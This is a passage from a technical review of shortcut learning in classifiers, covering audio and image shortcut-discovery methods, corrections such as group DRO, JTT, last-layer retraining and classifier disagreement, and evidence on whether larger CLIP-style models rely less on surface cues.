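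Bolaños and colleagues built a different system for sound recordings. It silences short segments of a recording to find the ones that most affect the classifier's output, and six audio-language models describe those segments. Another language model then summarizes the descriptions for each class, and the system keeps a concept if at least three of the six models agree on it.

The test used five sounds. For each one, a classifier was trained on clips in which that sound always came with a second one, such as applause with laughter. The classifier was then tested on clips with and without the second sound to see whether it had learned to rely on it. Its score is the average of two shares: the clips with the target sound that it recognized and the clips without the target sound that it rejected.

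| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Relevant concept reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four falls were statistically significant, so there were four shortcuts to find. The system clearly identified three. It described the fourth, the wind, only as a "continuous sound", which might still lead a listener to it. With so few cases, this result is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

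The wind shortcut is also less certain than it appears from the table, because the clips with and without wind were different recordings. A classifier that had never trained on birds with wind also scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so those clips were probably easier. That difference could account for nearly half of the fall from 0.889 to 0.713.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. The system didn't report clocks for the dog classifier, or the second sound for any of the five classifiers trained without it. But for the applause classifier, one of those five, it reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers attribute "explosion" to the audio models misidentifying applause. They regard the other two as further discoveries, since many of the applause clips also contained crowds or music. They didn't remove these sounds to test whether the classifier relied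 on them, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The third system looks for several visual shortcuts at once, but it needs a recorded attribute that might be spurious, such as the patient's sex in chest X-rays. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) train one extra network to predict that attribute and another to do the original task on balanced data. Image regions that influence both the audited classifier and the attribute network, after allowing for the balanced network, count as evidence of a shortcut. The system then groups images in which this evidence has a similar layout.

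They tested it on five image collections, using two network designs and strong correlations they had introduced themselves. In the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut evidence was mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs. The groups also helped to find mistakes, since the fifth of the test images that the system ranked as riskiest contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors. This isn't a hit rate for shortcuts, because an image can be difficult for other reasons, and the evaluation doesn't give a false-alarm rate either.

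Masking the regions that the system linked to the task usually reduced accuracy more than masking random ones, as expected. Masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but didn't consistently narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. Achara and colleagues call these tests inconclusive, partly because masking makes the images unnatural.

### Correlated cues and clean results

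When two cues usually occur together, one can take the blame for the other. Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities of "cow" for the same animal on four edited backgrounds (again with invented numbers):

| | Blue sky | Grey sky |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sand | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the sky might replace a photograph's whole background with grass and blue sky and see the probability fall from 0.90 to 0.35. Changing only the sky lowers it by 5 points, and changing only the ground lowers it by 50. *UNMASK* usually removes all the confirmed patterns in a text together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

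Changing one cue at a time can fail in the opposite way, by missing a cue that the classifier relies on. If a classifier answers "cow" whenever a photograph contains grass or a barn, removing only one of them from a photograph with both doesn't change the answer. Testing every combination solves this for two cues, but ten cues, each present or absent, have 1,024 combinations.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *UNMASK* can't detect a shortcut based on topic or writing style, because no simple line of code describes one. Even a thorough test rules out only the cue it tests. If adding a tag to 300 photographs changes none of the labels, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would change fewer than about 1 per cent of labels for similar photographs. The classifier could still rely on the padding, the lighting or a cue that nobody has thought of.

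To show that a classifier responds to the hidden cause, we need cases in which the cause and the suspected cues each vary without the other. For pneumothorax, these would be X-rays of untreated patients, who have air around the lung but no chest tube, and X-rays of patients whose lung has recovered but whose tube is still in place. A classifier that reports pneumothorax in the first group but not the second isn't relying on the tube. For jade, a classifier should give the same answer for a piece of nephrite before and after someone dyes it green, and different answers for white nephrite and white jadeite under the same lamp.

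The case is stronger if the result also holds for stones from new mines and photographs from new cameras, since other cues would probably differ there too. But a classifier that works from photographs could pass all these tests and still accept a good imitation. If the input includes a density reading, we can also change only that reading and see whether the answer changes with it.

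## Correcting a classifier that relies on a surface cue

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on the background of a photograph can try to correct it by further training. The choice of method depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the backgrounds. Some methods need a background label for every training photograph, others need labels for only a small set, and others use a first classifier's mistakes to infer which photographs are exceptions, meaning those whose background is unusual for their category. All of these methods need at least a few exceptions in the training data. If there are none, the developer has to add information from another source.

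### A cue label on every example

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built this dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and the same share of landbirds appear in forest. The rest are deliberately mismatched.

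| Training photographs | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land have about 1 per cent of the total weight. The simplest correction is to give all four groups the same total weight, so that one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In the weighted data, the background no longer predicts the label.

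Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to classify than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The worst possible mixture of the groups consists entirely of the worst group, so this also minimizes the training loss under the least favourable mixture. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

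1. Draw an example from some group $g$ and compute its loss.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

With $\eta_q = 0.1$, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22 per cent before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1 per cent, so the weights shift towards the groups the network is getting wrong.

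This wasn't enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, even if it has to memorize the 56 exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little for either objective to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the surface cue was gender. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent on test images. On Waterbirds, group DRO did help, with 76.9 per cent against 60.0 for ERM. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting every training example, so the choice of objective began to matter. ERM lost accuracy on the rare group and scored 37.8 per cent on CelebA, while group DRO scored 86.7.

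The next table shows worst-group accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method. The results come from ResNet-50 and BERT, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still use them as a reference point. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, in which words such as "never" correlate with the label "contradiction".

| | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
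|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Simple reweighting produced most of the gain on the image data but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because the network fitted the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent, which is expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that is usually correct.

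Waterbirds also made tuning easier than usual. Its validation set, the held-out examples used to choose settings, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer who split off part of the available training data would get a skewed validation set and much noisier estimates for the rare groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the cue on every training example is expensive. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which needs such labels only for a small set of examples. The last layer of a typical classifier computes weighted sums of the features from the earlier layers. Deep feature reweighting trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on this small set, in which all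 the groups are equally common.

Suppose a network computes two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, and the network calls it a landbird. On a balanced set, the background doesn't help predict the label, so a last layer refitted on that set should give it a weight near zero. The same waterbird then gets a positive score, although the features haven't changed.

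A last layer can only combine the features it receives. If changing it restores accuracy on waterbirds on land, those features must already have contained information about the bird, and the old last layer gave that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that networks trained with ERM learn features of both the object and the background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recount that a balanced set about a quarter of the size of the training set was enough to match methods such as group DRO.

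The method's success doesn't show where the network learned about birds. Researchers commonly start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the network may have learned the useful features before the biased training and kept them through it. This makes little difference when correcting an existing classifier, but it matters for predicting whether the method will work on a network trained from scratch.

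The useful features may also fail to reach the last layer, since networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They trained a new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also questions whether adjusting the last layer is enough. A good result on the balanced set shows that the new layer uses the bird more than the old one did, but the new layer may still use the background a little.

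### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to do without cue labels in the training set altogether. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a first classifier with ERM, but stop after $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
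4. Train a second classifier on the new set with ERM.

The method assumes that the first classifier learns the surface cue before the intended feature, so that its mistakes are mostly on the exceptions. Step 1 stops training early because a network trained for long enough might fit the exceptions too, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first classifier trained for 40 to 60 passes and less well outside that range.

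The assumption was only partly right even there. The error set included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but the published rates imply that only about 50 of its roughly 260 photographs were waterbirds on land and about 70 were landbirds on water. Nearly all the rest, more than half of the set, were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds make up only 23 per cent of the training set. The first classifier seems to have learned to favour "landbird" as well as to use the background, much like the network that Lim and colleagues trained on photographs of the same kind.

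The waterbirds on water in the error set were useful. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. When they instead replaced each misclassified photograph with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance of the groups, and the choice of photographs within each group hardly matters.

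In Liu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6 per cent with ERM, 86.7 with JTT and 91.4 with group DRO. Over four data sets, JTT closed 75 per cent of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. But they chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with cue labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA.

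On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labelled photographs worked as well as the full set. With half that number, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent. JTT therefore greatly reduces the labelling needed, but someone still has to know what the cue is.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods without using any group labels, even for tuning. On a registry of patients with acute coronary disease, JTT did substantially worse than ERM in the worst group. The paper's own method, MARLA, finds the directions in a network's features along which the examples it classifies with less confidence vary most, and learns a small correction restricted to those directions. MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven data sets, but it improved on ERM by 0.9 and 6.1 percentage points on the two clinical ones,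 far less than the gains on CelebA with labelled groups.

If the first classifier learned the intended feature instead of the cue, it would mostly get unusual or mislabelled examples wrong. Repeating a mislabelled example many times then trains the second classifier to reproduce the wrong label.

### When there are no exceptions

Reweighting fails completely when the surface cue and the label never come apart. Take the jade catalogues without their 50 exceptional stones, so that every jadeite is green and every nephrite is white. The reweighted training loss is

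$$\sum_{g} w_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

and the groups for white jadeite and green nephrite contain no examples. They contribute nothing to the sum however large their weights are. The colour rule and the density rule are both right about every stone in the other two groups, so they remain tied for every choice of weights.

Group DRO can't separate them either, because it takes the maximum over the same two groups. JTT's error set may contain hard stones but no stone whose colour is misleading. Retraining the last layer would help only with a balanced set from elsewhere, and invariant risk minimization would need environments where the correlation differed.

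Unlabelled data can help show which examples are worth labelling. Suppose a dealer has a tray of unidentified stones that includes some white jadeite and some green nephrite. The two rules disagree about these two kinds, so those stones are worth sending to a laboratory. But ordinary training produces only one rule and does not indicate what the other would be.

### Training classifiers to disagree

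*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, proposed training several classifiers at once, usually as separate last layers on a shared network. All of them must fit the labelled examples, but a penalty discourages them from giving related answers on the unlabelled ones. For classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the objective has roughly this form:

$$\sum_{k} L_{\text{labelled}}(f_k) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{j \neq k} I(f_j; f_k) \;+\; \lambda_2 R$$

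$I(f_j; f_k)$ is the mutual information between two classifiers' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one set of predictions gives no information about the other. $R$ keeps the proportions of the predicted classes plausible, so that a classifier can't avoid the penalty by labelling everything "jadeite". A person then chooses among the classifiers, either by labelling a few examples on which they disagree or by looking at pictures of what each one responds to.

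For the dealer's tray, training might ideally return one classifier that sorts by colour and another that sorts by density. A laboratory report on one white stone with a specific gravity of 3.33 would be enough to choose between them. With eight classifiers, three well-chosen stones could be enough, because each report might rule out half of the remaining classifiers. The method produced robust classifiers on several image and text tasks.

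However, penalizing mutual information can push the classifiers away from the rules we want. If half the stones are green, half are jadeite and one in ten is an exception, the colour rule and the density rule agree on 90 per cent of them, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. To reduce it to zero, the classifiers would have to agree on only half the stones, so at least one would have to depart from its rule.

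Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher and co-founder of Aligned AI, developed a related approach called concept extrapolation. It addresses the problem that a concept learned in one setting may split into several in another. For example, "jadeite" and "green stone" apply to the same stones in the auction catalogues but not in the dealer's tray. Armstrong proposes that when this happens, a system should work out the possible extensions of the concept, then choose among them cautiously or ask a person.

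The most developed version for classifiers is in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues. ACE trains classifiers to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled examples, which suits a tray where exceptions are a minority. On benchmarks where the cue and label were perfectly correlated, ACE matched or outperformed earlier methods, and it also coped with imperfect correlations. An earlier paper by Armstrong and colleagues, *CoinRun* (2023), applied the idea to a video game. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent could learn to go right instead of going for the coin. They report that their agent overcame this without new reward information.

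These results support the idea that disagreement between classifiers can reveal rules that ordinary training misses. They don't show that the intended rule will be among them. With two classifiers and three usable cues, training might produce one rule based on colour and another based on lighting, and a person could then choose only between two shortcuts. The unlabelled data must also contain cases where the cues conflict. If the dealer's tray came from the same auction house, the colour and density rules would agree on every stone in it, and any disagreement the penalty produced would reflect some other difference.

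### Five methods and eight exceptions

Developers are most likely to need correction when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under such conditions. Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three that draw on techniques for explaining classifiers:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the surface cue, and removes the variation along it.
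- RR-ClArC estimates the same kind of direction and then trains the network further, with a penalty when its output changes along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the category really changed. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

CFKD could in principle work even when the cue and the label are perfectly correlated, because it can create examples that break the correlation. In the smiling task described below, for example, changing only the watermark would give a smiling face the watermark of an unsmiling one.

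The study used five image tasks. In Squares, an artificial task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue was the brightness of the background. Two tasks used CelebA: recognizing a smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue, and recognizing blond hair, with gender as the cue. In Camelyon17, the classifier had to find cancer in tissue images, and the cue was a tint that depended on the hospital. In the last task, the classifier had to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue was their size.

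Each of the first four tasks came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label for 98 per cent of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed this way. Every version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The follicle collection kept its natural proportions and had 93 training images in its smallest group.

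Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each version and applied every method to the same biased network. The table shows average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in the four groups) when the methods received correct cue labels, which CFKD doesn't use.

| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
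| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
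| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. Group DRO and P-ClArC had smaller gains, but they were the only methods that beat the uncorrected network on all nine. None of the methods solved the problem. Even after CFKD, worst-group accuracy was below 70 per cent on six versions, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 it fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, partly because judging an edited tissue image requires expert knowledge.

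The comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information about the exceptions that the other methods didn't have. A real expert would have to judge about 4,000 images, since there would be four edited versions of each of the 1,000 images. Both researchers have also published work on CFKD, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

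Last-layer retraining, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, just 32 of them in most versions, instead of the recommended held-out data. The biased network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The method came second on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. The study shows that last-layer retraining is a poor choice when exceptions are extremely scarce, which is compatible with its earlier success on larger data sets.

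All the methods except CFKD also used cue labels to choose among trained networks, and two validation images per rare group are far too few for this. One extra mistake in such a group lowers the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A classifier that correctly classifies only 30 per cent of a rare group has a 9 per cent chance of getting both images right. If a developer tried 100 settings that all produced such classifiers, with independent results, about nine of them would get a perfect validation score for that group. On the asymmetric blond task, P-ClArC had its highest validation accuracy when applied to the first layer of the network, but its highest test accuracy when applied to the sixth.

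Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with cue labels from spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar explanation maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually had to pick out the groups by hand. On the symmetric smiling task, the analysis put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only a fifth of them had the right cue label. With labels from the analysis, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, which is worse than no correction.

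On symmetric Squares, the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8 per cent with the inferred labels and 79.6 per cent with the true ones. A seven-point gap from such similar labels suggests that much smaller differences between methods in the table may be due to chance. CFKD's advantage over last-layer retraining is too large and appears too often to be due to chance, but the ranking of the methods between them is less certain.

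### Whether reliance moves to another cue

Each of these corrections targets a particular cue or set of mistakes. A classifier that can no longer use one surface cue may rely more on another. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose half of a collection of photographs show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal in 95 per cent of them. A fence is a second surface cue, and guessing "cow" when there is a fence and "camel" when there isn't is right 92 per cent of the time. The animal's visible shape indicates the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Within each class, these three features are independent. The most accurate classifier adds up the evidence from all three, so shape and background together can outweigh a misleading fence.

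Suppose we reweight the photographs so that the background carries no information. The fence and the shape are then the only useful cues. When they conflict, the fence is more reliable, so the most accurate rule for the reweighted data always follows the fence.

| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand | 82.8% | 92% |
| Cows without a fence | 85.5% | 0% |

The correction made cows on sand easier for the classifier, as intended. But the classifier now relies entirely on the fence, which had been only one of three influences. Balancing the data for both background and fence would leave only the shape, which gives the right label for 90 per cent of every group. That requires eight groups instead of four, and only 2 in every 1,000 photographs show cows on sand without a fence. With ten binary cues and two labels there would be 2,048 groups, most of them probably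 empty.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove a more general result about group DRO. If a population has at least two groups, then leaving at least one of them out of the objective has one of two consequences. Either ERM's solution is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some solution that is optimal for those groups does worse than ERM on the omitted one. The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group does worse, or that training will find the harmful solution.

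*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, tested correction methods on images with more than one shortcut and found that reducing reliance on one could increase reliance on another. Delzer and Bender's study shows how easily a second shortcut can escape notice. When they searched for the hospital tint in the tissue images, their analysis instead picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the blond-hair task, it grouped portraits by background colour, not by gender. They didn't test whether correcting the intended cue made the networks rely more on the unintended ones.

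Imperfect knowledge of the cue can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO a label for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Trained on the resulting 64 groups, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the original four groups, compared with 86.7 per cent when it was given gender and 37.8 per cent for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender, however, so the experiment tests a badly measured cue and doesn't show whether an unrelated one would help.

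The objection therefore supports searching for shortcuts again after a correction, but it is a weak reason not to correct at all. A shift to another cue can improve the classifier if the new cue is more stable, such as a bird's shape instead of the water behind it, and can make it worse if the new cue is less stable. Worst-group accuracy for the corrected cue doesn't show which has happened. In the fence example, it rises by nine points even though the classifier becomes wrong about every cow without a fence.

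## Whether large pretrained models rely less on surface cues

Many of the classifiers discussed so far learned from a few thousand labelled examples. Developers now often start from a model that somebody has pretrained on hundreds of millions of examples from the web, and hope that such a model will rely less on surface cues. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. A classifier learns a shortcut because a surface cue and the label nearly always occur together in its training data.
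2. A broad enough collection contains many exceptions, such as cows on beaches, which break accidental correlations.
3. A larger model can represent the intended feature even when that feature is complicated.
4. A model that has seen the exceptions and can represent the intended feature will use that feature to classify.
5. So more data and larger models should move the decision boundary from the surface cue to the intended feature.

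The second premise holds better for correlations that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature, than for those that come from the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. More photographs won't remove the latter kind. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of 89 models on each class depended on that class's usual spurious cues. This dependence was strongly correlated between models (0.69 for an average pair), as one would expect if they had all learned from the same regularities.

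The fourth premise looks the weakest. Nagarajan and colleagues had already shown that a trained classifier can rely on the background even when the animal perfectly determines the label and some examples in the data break the usual pairing of animal and background.

### How CLIP matches an image to a caption

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, and its successors. One of CLIP's two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, $v$. The other, the text encoder, turns a caption into a list of the same length, $u$. Training brings the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart.

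To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a landbird". The classifier picks the caption whose list points in the direction most similar to the picture's:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{v \cdot u_i}{\|v\|\,\|u_i\|}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. Anyone can create a category by writing a caption, so the wording helps determine which images the category includes.

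*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how CLIP learns a surface cue. A caption rarely describes everything in a picture. If most pictures captioned "landbird" show a forest, associating "landbird" with forests helps CLIP pair pictures with captions, even though the caption doesn't mention a forest.

Suppose the image encoder produces only two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. After training, the text encoder maps the waterbird caption to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the landbird caption to $(-0.6, -0.8)$. A waterbird on land, $(1, -1)$, has a similarity of about $-0.14$ to the waterbird caption and $0.14$ to the landbird caption, so CLIP labels it a landbird.

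Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analysed linear encoders with one feature for the object and one for the background. They proved that if the background almost always matches the object in the training pairs and its signal is strong enough, a model trained on enough data misclassifies at least half of the pictures whose background conflicts with the object. For a background signal twice as strong as the object's, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, their formula gives an error rate of at least 66 per cent on those pictures.

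The theorem assumes that exceptions are very rare, but an experiment with more of them gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues made pictures of nine kinds of object and gave 80 per cent of each kind a particular background colour. Training CLIP further on these pictures with its usual objective made it no more robust than ordinary supervised training did. Captions that named the background colour didn't help either.

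The third premise, that these models can represent the intended feature, has better support. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) concludes that CLIP has learned both stable and spurious features but often uses the spurious ones. When the task was to tell spiders from crabs, CLIP recognized only about 42 per cent of the spiders on beaches, which is worse than guessing. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues separated objects from their backgrounds before classifying them, without retraining the classifier. Accuracy rose on all five collections they tested, in one case to 100 per cent, so the encoders could recognize the objects once the background was gone. However, one version of the method used the true label to decide which part of the picture to classify, which makes the task easier.

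### Fewer errors with the same cue

*SAGE* reports the zero-shot accuracy of two sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds, where the background conflicts with the bird in some groups of pictures. The smaller model, ViT-B/32, averaged 80.4 per cent and got 27.5 per cent in its worst group. The larger ViT-L/14 averaged 88.6 per cent and got 27.6 per cent in its worst group, so almost all of the improvement was in the other groups.

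The figures depend heavily on the captions and the version of the model. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognized 70.1 per cent of waterbirds on land and 88.3 per cent on water. That is a much smaller failure, but the model was still more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million.

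Accuracy can improve in every group without the background losing influence. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the bird to a score for the background, and a land background contributes 1.5 points towards "landbird". In a small model, a typical waterbird contributes only 1 point towards "waterbird", so the model misclassifies it on land. A larger model might get 3 points from the same bird and classify it correctly. But the background still contributes 1.5 points, which decides the answer when the bird is far away or partly hidden. To find out whether reliance has changed, researchers have to change only the background and measure how far the score moves.

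### A comparison of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is the broadest test so far of the argument from scale. It compares 194 publicly available models from 16 families. Eighty-five are CLIP models with vision transformers, and the others include SigLIP, SigLIP2, ConvNeXt, EVA and MobileCLIP2. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the values adjusted in training). Each was trained on one of 24 datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

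All the tests were zero-shot. Accuracy on ImageNet measured general ability, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars measured robustness. In CelebA, gender is a cue for blond hair. UrbanCars pictures show a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The label and the two cues each have two values, which makes eight groups. The captions named types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", because the words "urban" and "country" might have matched the background.

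The table gives rank correlations across the models. A correlation of 1 means that the models are in the same order on both quantities, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training-set size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

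Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet, but size made little difference on UrbanCars. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their captions with 80 standard templates, the correlation between model size and accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 0.19, so the earlier lack of a relationship was partly due to how the captions were worded.

Larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the researchers compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 such comparisons, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Its worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

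The fall on UrbanCars is weaker evidence than it looks. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, with every pair in a set compared. Scores also vary erratically with size. In one set, the four models scored 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 per cent, from smallest to largest. The average fall comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP2. In the other 17 comparisons, the larger model scored about 1.5 points higher on average. Increasing a model's size therefore doesn't reliably help on UrbanCars, but the evidence that it generally hurts is weak.

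Worst-group accuracy can also be low for a reason unrelated to either cue. A zero-shot classifier has no labelled examples to balance its captions, so it may label too many cars as city cars, whatever the scene. If it labelled 70 per cent of country cars as city cars regardless of the scene, its worst-group accuracy would be at most 30 per cent. This bias might explain some of the jumps.

The correlation between model size and accuracy weakened as more cues conflicted with the label, which is a more direct sign of reliance on those cues. It was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when the background conflicted, 0.25 when the second object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between training-set size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at exploiting context, which fits these figures. But larger models still tended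 to do slightly better when both cues conflicted, so the conflict seems to reduce the benefit of size without reversing it.

### More data and cleaner data

The results for training-set size look more encouraging, but the averages for individual training sets suggest that much of the benefit comes when small training sets are enlarged. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection of web images and captions in four sizes, and DataComp is a filtered version.

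| Training set | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp, 1 billion | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

A model that scores 3.8 per cent on ImageNet can hardly recognize anything, so some of the early gain on UrbanCars probably comes from learning what cars look like. Between 1 billion and 12.8 billion pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 21 points while worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars didn't improve. The rows average over different models, so small differences mean little.

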